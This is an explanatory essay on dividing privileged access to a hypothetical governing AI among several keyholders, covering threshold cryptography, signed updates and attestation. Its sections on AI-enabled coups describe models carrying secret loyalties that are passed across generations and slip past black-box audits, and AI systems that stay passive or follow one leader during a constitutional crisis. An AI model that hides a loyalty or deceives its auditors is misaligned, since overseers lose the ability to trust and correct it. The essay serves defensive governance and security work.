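# Threshold and multi-key control over privileged access to a governing AI

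## What is privileged access to a governing AI, and why split it?

A governing AI is an AI system that makes or carries out decisions for a state, or for the world, with little case-by-case human approval. No country has one, but governments have begun to rely on AI. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that over 60% of US federal employees use AI daily, and that agencies now use it for work that includes intelligence analysis and military operations.

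Privileged access to an AI is the power to copy it, run it without safeguards, change it, override it or stop it, or to change the rules on who may do these things. If an AI ever awarded a country's contracts, paid its pensions and directed its police, much of the real power would lie with whoever had this access. Threshold control, also called multi-key control, is a proposal to divide the access among several keyholders. Each keyholder is a person or body with one share of a key, or one vote on its use, and none can act alone.

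Albania offers a small, early example of the worry. In September 2025 its government named an AI system called Diella a cabinet minister to oversee public procurement. Prime Minister Edi Rama promised tenders free from corruption, and the president's decree gave him direct responsibility for the system (Tirana Times, 2025). Within a year prosecutors were investigating the agency that built it. They accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The investigation was still open in November 2026. Diella is far from being a governing AI (it started as a chatbot, and Rama speaks of it evaluating tenders "eventually"), and the reported accusations don't involve tampering with software. Still, an AI minister that can't be bribed does little to prevent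 corruption if the people who can modify it take bribes.

### Six powers

"Access" covers several different things. Suppose that an AI awards a country's public contracts and pays its pensions. Six powers over it matter.

- Copying the weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. An engineer walks out with them on a drive. With enough computers, the engineer can now run or alter a private version, and switching off the official one makes no difference to it.
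- Running the model without safeguards. A minister opens a session with the usual refusals stripped out and gets a plan for ruining the opposition's donors.
- Changing the weights or the standing instructions, meaning the text that applies to every case the system handles. A contractor adds one line that favours bidders from a certain list.
- Overriding a decision. The system turns down a bid for a bridge, and an official awards the contract anyway.
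- Shutting the system down. Operators switch it off after it starts cancelling pensions by mistake.
- The amendment power, which is the power to change the keyholders, the threshold or the rules of access themselves. A committee of keyholders votes out two awkward members, then cuts the approvals needed for retraining from six to two.

All six have legitimate uses, and somebody has to hold them, but their effects differ in reach. The override affects one bridge, while the extra line of instructions affects every contract from that day on and may go unnoticed for years. Nobody can recall a copied set of weights. Whoever holds the amendment power can rewrite the rules of access to grant themselves the other five.

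### How a small group could use them

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the most detailed account of the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought in April 2025. They argue that if AI surpassed top human experts at weapons design, strategy, hacking and other skills useful for seizing power, it would add three risk factors for a coup, even in established democracies.

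One is an AI workforce loyal to institutional leaders. This loyalty need not be secret. A head of state is often also the formal head of the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to ask that military AI obey the head of state's orders. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that programming robot soldiers to follow the commander in chief might be entirely legal under current US law. A rushed deployment in wartime would make such a command structure even more likely. Of the six powers, the leader here controls the standing instructions.

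Secret loyalty uses the same power covertly. An AI system appears to serve the institution while it works for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues think an executive at a leading AI company is the most likely culprit. In their scenario, the executive replaces human researchers with obedient AI and has that AI build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation then passes the loyalty on, until the military buys a system that carries it. By then the loyalty would predate any keys the military might issue. Finding it could be hard. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that audits without access to a model's internals mostly missed loyalties planted in test models.

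The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, many employees of AI companies could use models with few safeguards. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to restrict this access as the models grow more dangerous, and a chief executive or head of state to demand an exemption on grounds of productivity or national security. Once AI can do AI research, hardly anyone else needs to be involved. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, extends the concern to a whole state. If one company pulled far enough ahead, the police and the military might have to rely on its AI for protection against that same AI. If the company trained it to obey the chief executive, she writes, the government would in effect be in the hands of foreign double agents.

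Nobody has observed such a coup, so estimates of its likelihood are judgements. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. That figure combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so it should not be given much weight. The breakdown is more useful. More than half of the risk involves a head of government, while the routes that involve only a company's leaders add up to about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government first. If this is even roughly right, a scheme that guards against rogue executives but leaves the keys with the head of government leaves the larger risk in place.

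### The refusals that would disappear

Would-be autocrats have always depended on other people, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will fire, clerks who will process orders and workers who will turn up. Any of these people can refuse, leak the plan or work slowly. In the AXRP interview, Davidson gave the example of Ghana, where a military government met such widespread dissatisfaction that it handed power back. He also said that soldiers in the United States strongly oppose breaking the law and expect the same of one another, so a president who wanted their help in a coup would be asking a great deal of them.

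If AI that follows orders replaces these people, this check disappears even if the constitution stays the same. Strikes also lose their force, because people are no longer needed to do the strikers' jobs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower version that requires no plotter. It argues that states and economies have served human interests because they needed human participation, and that institutions will lose this incentive as machines take over the work. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the Forethought report, said in an interview introduced by Zershaaneh Qureshi that checks and balances evolved over centuries at human speeds, and that it is not clear they will carry over to AI speeds.

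Splitting the keys is an attempt to restore some of the power to refuse. It is a limited replacement, because perhaps nine keyholders would each have a lot of that power, whereas it used to be spread in small amounts across many thousands of soldiers and civil servants.

Perhaps for that reason, Davidson and colleagues treat shared approval as one safeguard among many. They want AI developers to add rules against helping with coups to their models' specifications, have independent groups test whether the models follow them, and audit models for secret loyalties. Security should hold even against the company's most senior people. Developers should also share information about their models, and access to their capabilities, with several independent parties. Governments should make these measures compulsory, strengthen oversight of the leading projects and buy military AI from more than one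 provider. They should avoid merging all development into a single project unless other risks require it, and no one person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

Several of the detailed suggestions amount to multi-key control. A company could require permission from multiple parties before anyone runs a model without safeguards. Different teams could handle different stages of training, and more than one person could review all the code. Orders to large groups of autonomous weapons could need approval from several people, with more approvers for bigger changes of objective and possibly a court with a veto. For AI research that could serve good or bad ends, models might refuse to help until several named individuals sign off, and projects that use a lot of computing power might need more signatures. Davidson and colleagues concede that two people can conspire to get around code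 review, and that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards while gaining power. They answer that one side can't remove some safeguards alone, such as terms of service between a company and a government. Cotra also wants internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly retraining a model, and adds that a third party would have to verify them.

### Counting keys

If there is only one key, its holder can do everything. A two-person rule bars anyone from performing or having access to a sensitive operation alone. A k-of-n threshold generalises this rule by requiring at least k of the n keyholders to act together. Unanimity is the extreme case, in which k equals n. Cryptographers can split a key so that the mathematics enforces the threshold.

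In a k-of-n threshold, k keyholders are needed to act and n − k + 1 are needed to block, because the refusals must leave fewer than k keyholders. With a 6-of-9 threshold, three refusals leave six keyholders, enough to act, but four leave only five.

| Arrangement | Number needed to act | Number needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Single key | 1 | 1 |
| Any one of nine | 1 | 9 |
| Two-person rule, nine eligible people | 2 | 8 |
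| 5-of-9 | 5 | 5 |
| 6-of-9 | 6 | 4 |
| Unanimity of nine | 9 | 1 |

The number of keyholders needed to approve an action and the number needed to block it always add up to n + 1, which is ten when there are nine keyholders. Requiring one more approval makes misuse harder, but it also reduces by one the number of keyholders needed to obstruct. These numbers don't depend on motive. If six approvals are required, a plotter who bribes or threatens six keyholders can act just as six honest ones can, and losing four shares in a fire blocks an action just as four refusals would.

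### Powers that enable and powers that stop

The six powers need not have the same threshold. Copying the weights, removing the safeguards and retraining the model are enabling powers, which let somebody do something new with the AI. A wrongful use may be impossible to undo, whereas a few days' delay usually does little harm, which is a reason to set a high threshold. Shutdown is a stopping power, and delaying it tends to do more harm than using it wrongly. If shutdown required six of nine keyholders, like retraining, four keyholders could keep a malfunctioning AI running against the wishes of the other five. Under a 3-of-9 rule, it would take seven to block a shutdown.

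The military proposals from Davidson and colleagues have this asymmetry. Several people must approve an order to a large group of autonomous weapons, but one court could veto it. The proposals also include a separate off-switch, hard-coded so that it does not depend on the AI's trained behaviour.

Stopping is not always the safe choice, though. A country that depends on an AI for its pensions and policing could suffer badly if any three people can turn it off, and the three might use the threat to extract concessions. Inaction can also help a coup. In the AXRP interview, Davidson remarked that a plotter might need only 10% of the military's AI systems to be secretly loyal, provided that the other 90% do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Overrides are hard to classify, because cancelling a drone strike and ordering one that the AI has refused are both overrides but should have different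 thresholds. The amendment power needs a threshold at least as high as the highest one it can change. If retraining takes six keyholders and amendment takes five, five people can lower the retraining threshold to five and then retrain.

### The case for splitting, and a first objection

The best argument for dividing access is that misusing it would then require a conspiracy. An official who holds the only key can decide alone to use it. Under a 6-of-9 threshold, the same official has to persuade five other keyholders, and anyone approached may report the attempt. Davidson and colleagues suspect that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act only if they had an easy opportunity. A threshold removes that opportunity, even if it could not stop a determined and well-connected plotter. Powerful people also have a selfish reason to agree to a threshold, as long as none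 of them knows who would otherwise hold the single key.

Splitting access also gives a minority of keyholders a veto. If six of nine must agree, any four can block the repair of a faulty pension rule, hold out for favours, or protect an AI whose decisions suit them. Lowering the threshold by one means that blocking takes one more keyholder and capture takes one fewer. With nine keyholders, no threshold can make blocking and capture both require more than five.

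Even all nine keyholders together could still count as an extreme concentration of power, which nonplus defines as fewer than 25 people controlling the future. Giving everybody access would not obviously solve this, because dangerous capabilities would then be harder to monitor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats neither concentrated nor widely spread access as safe in itself, and makes the outcome depend on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions. Davidson and colleagues warn against training very capable AI to defer completely to a committee that interprets its rules, because the committee could then stage a coup itself. Courts interpret the law today without posing that threat, since an army would probably ignore a supreme court that baselessly claimed the powers of the legislature and the executive. If a governing AI had replaced the army and obeyed any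 six valid keys, nobody would be left who could refuse to carry out the keyholders' orders.

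## How does threshold cryptography split a key?

Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) enforces a threshold by giving each person a single number. It starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. To do this with padlocks, they need one lock for every group of five, which none of the five can open and all the others can. That takes 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. A 6-of-9 threshold would take 126 locks.

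A cryptographic key can be split because it is a very large number. Anyone who knows this number can sign orders or decrypt files. Shamir showed how to turn the number into n shares so that any k of them are enough to recover it, while k − 1 of them reveal nothing about it.

### Points on a curve

Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. In general, k points with different x-values determine exactly one polynomial of degree k − 1 or less. Shamir's method uses this fact in four steps.

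1. Choose a prime number p larger than both the secret and the number of keyholders. All arithmetic is modulo p, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by p.
2. Write down a polynomial of degree k − 1 whose constant term is the secret and whose other coefficients are random.
3. Give keyholder 1 the polynomial's value at x = 1, keyholder 2 its value at x = 2, and so on.
4. To recover the secret, any k keyholders combine their points to find the value at x = 0, where only the constant term is left.

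In a 3-of-5 scheme with p = 17 and a secret of 7, the random coefficients might be 3 and 5, which gives the polynomial f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x². At x = 2 it equals 33, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 17, so the second share is 16. The five shares, for x = 1 to 5, are 15, 16, 10, 14 and 11.

Now keyholders 1, 2 and 3 meet. The value at zero is a weighted sum of their shares, with weights that depend only on which keyholders are present (this is called Lagrange interpolation). Keyholder 1's weight is (0 − 2)(0 − 3) divided by (1 − 2)(1 − 3), or 6/2 = 3. The same calculation gives −3 for keyholder 2 and 1 for keyholder 3. So the secret is 3·15 − 3·16 + 1·10 = 7. If keyholders 3, 4 and 5 meet instead, their weights are 10, −15 and 6, and they get 100 − 210 + 66 = −44. Adding 17 three times gives 7 again.

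If only keyholders 1 and 2 conspire, they know the shares 15 and 16, so the formula reduces to "the secret equals the third share minus 3". The secret is 0 if the third share is 3, 1 if it is 4, and so on through all seventeen possibilities. Exactly one polynomial fits each possible secret, and because the coefficients were random, each secret is equally likely. The two conspirators therefore know no more about the secret than somebody with no shares, and a faster computer would not help them. Real keys use far larger primes, and one common choice has 76 digits.

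Shamir suggested setting n to 2k − 1, as in a 5-of-9 threshold. The group can then recover the key after losing four shares, and a thief who steals four of the remaining five still cannot recover it. The ratio can also vary by purpose. The internet's root key has a 3-of-7 rule for routine use and a 5-of-7 rule for recovery from backup.

### Using a key without assembling it

Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share of the key. A signing device accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Shamir pointed out that the device stores no secrets between uses, so nobody has to protect it against inspection. It does need protection against tampering, because anyone who alters it to keep the rebuilt key can sign every cheque from then on. With a governing AI, six keyholders might meet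 to approve one repair to a pension rule and unknowingly give a technician who has altered the device full access to the system.

Later schemes avoid this by never rebuilding the key in any single place. Instead, several parties jointly carry out the calculation that needs the key, as Brandão and Peralta (2026) describe in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

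The main application is the threshold signature. In an ordinary digital signature, the signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A governing AI's servers could refuse to load new weights unless the file carried a valid signature. The servers would then be the enforcement point, the device, program or person that allows an action only after checking that enough keyholders have agreed.

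Keyholders can sign jointly because the private key is a weighted sum of their shares, and each keyholder can compute their own term alone. In a Schnorr signature, a widely used type, the signer picks a fresh random number r and publishes a disguised version of it. A formula combines this disguised number, the message and the public key into a number c, called the challenge. The signer's answer is r + c × (private key).

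Suppose that keyholders 1, 2 and 3 pick the random numbers 4, 9 and 1, and that the challenge is 2. Each of them adds the random number to challenge × weight × share:

- Keyholder 1: 4 + 2·3·15 = 94, which is 9 modulo 17.
- Keyholder 2: 9 − 2·3·16 = −87, which is 15.
- Keyholder 3: 1 + 2·1·10 = 21, which is 4.

The answers add up to 28, or 11 modulo 17. A single signer with the key 7 and the random number 14 (4 + 9 + 1) would have computed the same answer, 14 + 2·7 = 28, but here nobody ever had to handle the key. The random numbers also protect the shares, since someone who sees keyholder 1's answer of 9 can't work out the share of 15 without knowing the 4.

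Threshold decryption works the same way. In ElGamal encryption, the reader of a file has to raise a certain number to the power of the private key. Each keyholder instead raises it to the power of weight × share, and multiplying the results adds the exponents. A group could unlock an encrypted copy of an AI's weights this way. A signature approves only one message, but decryption produces a plain file that the recipient can copy, so its effect is much harder to contain.

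### FROST, and the simpler alternative

The toy calculation above is a simplified version of FROST, which Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specified in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*. The document records the consensus of an internet research group but is not an official standard.

FROST produces a signature in two rounds, with a coordinator passing messages between the keyholders. In round one, each participating keyholder generates two secret random numbers and sends disguised versions of them to the coordinator. In round two, the coordinator sends everyone the message to be signed and the full list of disguised numbers. The keyholders check these, each compute a part of the signature and send it back, and the coordinator adds the parts together. The result passes the same check as a signature by one person with one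 key.

Each keyholder uses two random numbers so that one can be multiplied by a factor calculated from the message and the whole list. This ties the answer to one message and one group of signers, and it blocks forgery attacks that worked on earlier schemes. Keyholders must never reuse a random number. Each answer is an equation with three unknowns, the two random numbers and the share, so an attacker with three answers made from the same pair could solve for the share.

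The coordinator has no secret information and can't forge a signature, even with the help of k − 1 corrupt keyholders. It can still obstruct, because it chooses who takes part and can stop forwarding messages. (Connolly and colleagues also describe a version without a coordinator, in which keyholders message one another directly.) A single bad answer spoils the signature, but the coordinator can test each answer separately, identify who sent the bad one and start again with somebody else. A keyholder who never replies is harder to deal with, because in FROST a refusal looks the same as a broken connection.

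Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check a message's content before signing it, but no keyholder can read a file of new weights, which is billions of numbers long. If six keyholders sign whatever the coordinator sends, they provide hardly more protection than the coordinator alone.

A simpler way to enforce a threshold is to collect separate signatures. Each of the nine keyholders has an ordinary key, and the enforcement point stores the nine public keys and counts the valid signatures. This needs no joint calculation and leaves a record of who signed. Removing a public key from the list immediately makes that keyholder's key useless. FROST signatures, however, stay the same size however many people sign, and any device that can check ordinary Schnorr signatures of the right type can check them too. Neither method stops an intruder who can rewrite the enforcement point, because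 the intruder can replace the public keys.

Separate signatures look like the better default for approving changes to a governing AI. Nine signatures take up almost no space, and they show who approved what, which the public would usually want to know. Separate signing keys can't jointly decrypt a file, though, so protecting stored weights would still need a split key.

### Making a key that nobody has ever held

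In the scheme described so far, a person or machine called the dealer chooses the polynomial and hands out the shares. The keyholders have to trust the dealer to use good random numbers, keep the secret values confidential, and delete them afterwards. A dealer who keeps a copy is a single point of control, meaning one person, body or component that can alone exercise or block a supposedly shared power.

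Distributed key generation removes the dealer by making every keyholder a dealer for part of the key. Suppose our five keyholders secretly pick 4, 9, 11, 2 and 15, which add up to 41, or 7 modulo 17. Each keyholder hides their number as the constant term of a random polynomial, sends every colleague one point on it, and keeps one point. Everyone then adds up the points they hold. Each total is a point on the sum of the five polynomials, and the constant term of that sum is 7. The group now has a 3-of-5 sharing of a key that no one has seen and no two of them can work out. Companies can already use this approach. For example, Ethereum IPTF, a group that writes technical patterns for institutions on the Ethereum blockchain, has a design for safeguarding banks' digital assets that starts with distributed key generation so that no machine ever holds the full key.

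A dishonest dealer can also hand out bad shares. If keyholder 5 receives 12 instead of 11, then keyholders 3, 4 and 5 will compute 13 instead of 7, and they may not discover the error until an emergency in which they need the key. A dealer could secretly give working shares to only a few friends.

Verifiable secret sharing lets keyholders check their shares when they receive them. The dealer also publishes disguised coefficients, which in the example are g⁷, g³ and g⁵, where g is a publicly known element of a group in which g¹⁷ = 1. Keyholder 2, whose share is 16, multiplies g⁷ by (g³)² and (g⁵)⁴ and gets g³³. Since g¹⁷ = 1, this equals g¹⁶, so the share is correct. With numbers this small, anybody could find the 7 in g⁷ by trial and error. Recovering the exponent is called the discrete logarithm problem, and no one has published a feasible way to solve it on ordinary computers for the groups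 used in practice. When a dealer creates a FROST key, the keyholders must also confirm that they have all received the same disguised coefficients, and stop if they have not.

### Changing shares and keyholders

A spy might steal one share a year until they had enough to recover the key. Shamir proposed replacing the polynomial from time to time with a new one that has the same constant term. The keyholders can do this by adding a polynomial whose constant term is zero. If they add x + 2x² to the example, the shares change as follows (all modulo 17).

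| Keyholder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 15 | 16 | 10 | 14 | 11 |
| Amount added | 3 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| New share | 1 | 9 | 14 | 16 | 15 |

The new shares of keyholders 1, 2 and 3 give 3·1 − 3·9 + 14 = −10, which is still 7 modulo 17. A spy who stole the first two shares before the change and the third afterwards gets 3·15 − 3·16 + 14 = 11, which is wrong. Refreshing doesn't need a dealer either, because each keyholder can contribute a random polynomial with a constant term of zero. The public key stays the same, so nobody has to update the enforcement point. *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*, by Boneh, Partap and Rotem, extends refreshing to signatures that identify their signers.

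The old shares can still be combined after a refresh, however. The numbers 15, 16 and 10 will always give 7, and 7 is still the key. Refreshing therefore works only if fewer than k old shares survive, so at least n − k + 1 keyholders have to destroy theirs. With a 6-of-9 threshold, that is four people. They can't prove that they did it, since anyone might have a photograph or a forgotten backup. Shamir noted the same difficulty with departing executives, whose shares are gone only when the executives have made them inaccessible even to themselves.

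To add a sixth keyholder, the group gives that person the original polynomial's value at x = 6, which is 1, and everyone else keeps their shares. The threshold becomes 3-of-6, and the number of people needed to block rises from three to four. To remove someone, the rest refresh their shares and leave that person out. A group can also pass the key to a different group with a different threshold. Each old keyholder treats their own share as a secret and splits it among the new keyholders, who combine the pieces using the same weights as before.

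That last procedure needs only k of the old keyholders, so a split key can't enforce a higher threshold for changing its keyholders than for using it. Any six people who can sign with the key can also rebuild it and give it to a new group, or to one person. If a constitution required eight of nine keyholders to approve a change of keyholders, it would need a separate key for amendments and an enforcement point that rejected amendments signed with any other key.

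When the keyholders don't trust one another to erase old shares, it is safer to generate a new key and configure the enforcement point to reject the old one. This works for signatures, but it doesn't protect an encrypted file that somebody has already copied, because the old key will still open the copy.

### Weights and blocs

A k-of-n threshold gives every keyholder equal weight, but keyholders are rarely interchangeable. One remedy is to give some of them several shares. In Shamir's example of a company, the president has three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one, and a cheque needs three shares. Any three executives can sign it, as can a vice-president with one colleague, or the president alone. This is convenient for the company, but it shows how easily weights can undo a threshold, since the president is a single point of control even though the rule requires three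 shares.

A system can also require agreement across groups. Suppose nine keyholders come from three blocs of three. Under a plain 6-of-9 rule, two blocs can act without the third. The system can instead require two members from each bloc by writing the key as a sum of three random numbers modulo p, giving each bloc one of the numbers, and splitting that number 2-of-3 within the bloc. Without two members of every bloc, at least one term of the sum is missing and the key could be any value modulo p.

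Acting still takes six people, but they must include two from each bloc, and only 27 of the 84 possible groups of six do. This stops two factions from acting without the third. It also makes blocking much easier, since any two members of the same bloc can do it, whereas the plain rule requires four refusals. The number needed to act and the number needed to block therefore add up to eight, not n + 1 as under the plain rule.

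Cryptographers can enforce far more complicated rules than these, as long as adding people to an approved group never makes it unapproved. But complicated rules may need many more shares and are harder for outsiders to check.

### Collusion, and finding out who colluded

A conspiracy of k keyholders can secretly defeat any of these schemes. Six out of nine can meet without the other three knowing, rebuild the key and each take home a copy. Any one of them can then act alone. With a FROST key, the signature on a secret order looks exactly like one on an honest order. The design from Ethereum IPTF logs approvals and refusals, but conspirators with the whole key can bypass the official system, so the log would not record what they do.

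Sometimes an attacker can get an unauthorized signature without a conspiracy. In an example from the same design, a bank needs two out of three departments (compliance, operations and treasury) to approve moving a bond. A program called a policy engine checks each request against the bank's rules and passes it to machines that hold the shares. An attacker who takes over the policy engine can release signatures that break those rules, so the threshold is only as secure as whatever checks the human approvals.

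Naming the signers would at least make a conspiracy riskier. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2023) distinguishes private threshold signatures, which reveal nothing about who signed, from accountable ones, which identify every signer. In *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (2022), Boneh and Komlo propose combining the two, so that the public cannot tell who signed but anyone with a secret tracing key can. The scheme must also stop a group of signers from framing somebody else.

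Which type suits a governing AI depends on the threats its keyholders face. If signers' names are public, voters and courts can hold them responsible, but a plotter can also confirm that a bribed keyholder did what they were paid to do, or punish those who signed an order to shut the system down. A tracing key avoids some of this, but its holder can find out who signed every order, which would also be valuable to a plotter, so it might make sense to split the tracing key as well.

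Signatures identify only the people who sign, but a keyholder could instead sell a share and leave the rest to somebody else. Handing over the share itself would be risky if the buyer could show it to the police, so cryptographers consider a seller who hides one or more shares inside a program, called a reconstruction box, that outputs the key when the buyer enters enough other shares. With traceable secret sharing, an investigator who obtains a box can work out whose shares are inside by giving it various inputs and examining the outputs.

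Goyal, Song and Srinivasan introduced traceable secret sharing in 2021, and Boneh, Partap and Rotem made it efficient in *Traceable Secret Sharing* (2024). In *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*, Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025) showed that the guarantees of all earlier schemes fail for boxes that are easy to build. They proposed stricter definitions, and schemes that meet them for rules richer than k-of-n. Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) objected that the earlier schemes assume every share was valid to begin with. Dey, Hajra and colleagues (2026) point out that the earlier schemes also depend on a designated investigator with private tracing keys.

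The most recent results on tracing are mixed. In *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes*, Farràs and Guiot (2026) constructed a scheme whose tracing doesn't depend on any hard mathematical problem. They also proved an impossibility result for boxes that remember earlier inputs, and a competent seller would presumably build that kind, since any ordinary program can store data. Tracing also doesn't help against a large conspiracy. In *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing*, Qiao, Long and colleagues (2026) explain that k or more keyholders can rebuild the secret themselves and leak it directly, which leaves nothing useful to trace. Tracing might therefore discourage a keyholder from selling a share, but it wouldn't deter a group of six that wants to seize control.

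### What depends on unsolved mathematics

The secrecy of Shamir's shares does not depend on any mathematical problem being hard to solve. If the coefficients were truly random, two shares from a 3-of-5 split reveal nothing about the key, even to someone with unlimited computing power.

FROST signatures have no such guarantee. The public key determines the private key, and only the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem stops an attacker from calculating the private key from the public one. An attacker who could solve that problem would need no shares, whether the threshold was 2-of-9 or 9-of-9. The disguised coefficients that keyholders use to check their shares have the same weakness. A large enough quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem, and an AI that was good at finding new attacks might also be a threat.

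Brandão and Peralta note that NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signatures by 2035, except in combination with a quantum-resistant method. NIST has already standardised replacements such as ML-DSA, a signature based on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). No one has proved that these problems are hard either, but researchers know of no efficient quantum attack on them.

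The quantum-resistant replacements are harder to split. An ML-DSA signer has to discard any attempt that would leak information about the key, and a group has to make this decision jointly without revealing its shares. Researchers have found ways to do this. *LaTSEC* (2026) presents a different lattice-based threshold signature, which can also identify signers who misbehave. *Threshold Signatures in the Head* (Feneuil, Rivain and colleagues, 2026) cites results showing that, for another family of quantum-resistant signatures, splitting requires either a prohibitive amount of joint calculation or signatures that grow with the number of signers.

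In *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices*, Wright, Abadi and Puthoor (2026) built three threshold signature schemes that don't depend on any hard problem, including a k-of-n version without a dealer. Even on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, each keyholder needed at most about a quarter of a second to sign, and each check took at most about two seconds. But only recipients enrolled in advance can check a signature, using secret material of their own, and the keys typically work only once or for a limited time. An AI's servers could be enrolled, but journalists and ordinary citizens could not check the signatures for themselves, which is a serious drawback if the aim is to let the public see that nobody has bypassed the keyholders.

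### NIST's threshold project

Most of these methods still have no official standard. NIST held its first workshop on threshold cryptography in 2019 and published its call for submissions in January 2026, asking research teams for specifications, open-source code, performance measurements and notes on patents. Submitted threshold schemes need a proof of security against participants who actively cheat. Their outputs must also be interchangeable with ordinary ones. For example, a device that checks normal signatures must accept a jointly made one.

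Teams had to present a preview before submitting a full package. NIST received 60 previews in three rounds of 26, 10 and 24. They include FROST, three designs for splitting ML-DSA, LaTSEC, and several methods of distributed key generation. The original timetable set a deadline of 19 October 2026 for full packages and scheduled a first report for about 2027. But the last preview talks took place on 13 October, and by late November NIST had not confirmed a new deadline.

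The process is meant to produce reference material for later recommendations, so even a report delivered on time would not be a standard. A government that wanted to split a signing key today could follow the published FROST specification, but it would need a plan for moving to a quantum-resistant scheme. It would then have to create a new key and new shares, and update every enforcement point that accepted the old key.

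## What can keys control in an AI system, and what can they not?

Keys can protect part of an AI system through encryption or signature checks. Encryption makes a file useless to anyone without the key, wherever the file ends up. A signature check makes a machine reject files or orders that don't carry enough valid signatures, but it protects only the machines that run the check. *OML* (Cheng, 2025) describes developers who want customers to run a model on their own computers but to get permission before each use. Handing out the weights with a small program that checks for permission doesn't work, because customers can find the check and remove it.

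Anyone with an unencrypted copy of a governing AI's weights could do the same, so signature checks do little good unless the weights are also encrypted. The six powers then need locks like these.

| Power | Lock | Enforcement point |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Encryption, with a key that goes only to approved machines | The service that releases the key |
| Running the model without safeguards | The same key, withheld from any program that lacks the safeguards | The same service |
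| Changing the weights or standing instructions | Signatures on each new version | The servers that load it |
| Overriding a decision | Signatures on the order | The payment or procurement system that carries it out |
| Shutting the system down | A signed stop order, or a run permit that expires | The chips or servers |
| Amending the rules of access | Signatures on the new list of keyholders and thresholds | Every device that stores the list |

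Many safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, so anyone with the unencrypted weights can run the model without them. The second lock therefore has to cover the whole package, including the filters and the standing instructions.

It is safer for the system that acts on the AI's decisions to check the keyholders' signed override orders, because an order sent to the AI itself would take effect only if the model followed it. For example, a procurement office's software might accept either the AI's choice of bidder or an override with six valid signatures, and the AI would have no control over which one the software used.

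### Releasing weights only to approved machines

An AI model can't run while its weights are encrypted, so a machine has to decrypt them, and whoever runs that machine could copy them. The usual safeguard is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides data from the machine's operator and can prove which program it is running. The chipmaker NVIDIA supports this on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips, according to its *Confidential AI Solutions*.

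NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains how a machine gets the key to an encrypted model. A program inside the machine's protected memory requests the key from an outside service, the key broker. In a check called attestation, the processor produces cryptographic evidence of the hardware and software it is running, and a second service compares the evidence with a list of approved configurations. If everything matches, the broker sends the key, and the program decrypts the model inside the protected memory, where the operator can't read it.

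Another NVIDIA design leaves the encrypted model and its keys under the control of the model's provider. For a governing AI, that would make the provider a single point of control. A group could instead split the key among nine brokers, each run by a different keyholder and each checking the evidence independently. Six brokers would have to release their shares before the protected program could rebuild the key.

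Several organisations have already used protected processors to share a model without handing it over. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2026 pilot in which two outside bodies, AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. The software handled the submission and approval of each party's code and files, then ran them in protected processors. The testers had no access to the weights, and Google DeepMind never saw the questions or the answers. The machines belonged to Google's cloud service, so the testers relied on the hardware to keep their questions from Google. A 2024 trial had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

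This protection has gaps. As NVIDIA acknowledges, attestation shows that a machine is running the approved program but can't rule out security flaws in that program. Protected processors also don't keep an AI available, because an operator can refuse to run the program or switch it off. Researchers have published physical attacks on these processors, so the machines still need guards and inspections. Everyone involved also has to trust the chip maker.

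### Following one update

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the most detailed design for signed updates. In it, AI chips would enforce rules that several parties have agreed on. Each chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. A companion report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), places this processor between the chip and the outside world, where it can read everything that goes in or out and block the chip from operating.

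The guarantee processor would count signatures on a hash of the update, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file. It would count only one signature from each keyholder, since otherwise one person could sign six times.

Suppose a governing AI underpays pensioners who once worked abroad, and a team wants to retrain it. If the AI used both attestation and signed updates, the repair might go as follows.

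1. The team asks for the current weights. Training changes the weights, so the training machine must be able to decrypt them. The enforcement points are the key brokers, which release their shares only to a machine running the approved training program.
2. The program trains a new version in protected memory, encrypts it and publishes its hash. Here the enforcement point is the training program, which must have no function for exporting plain weights.
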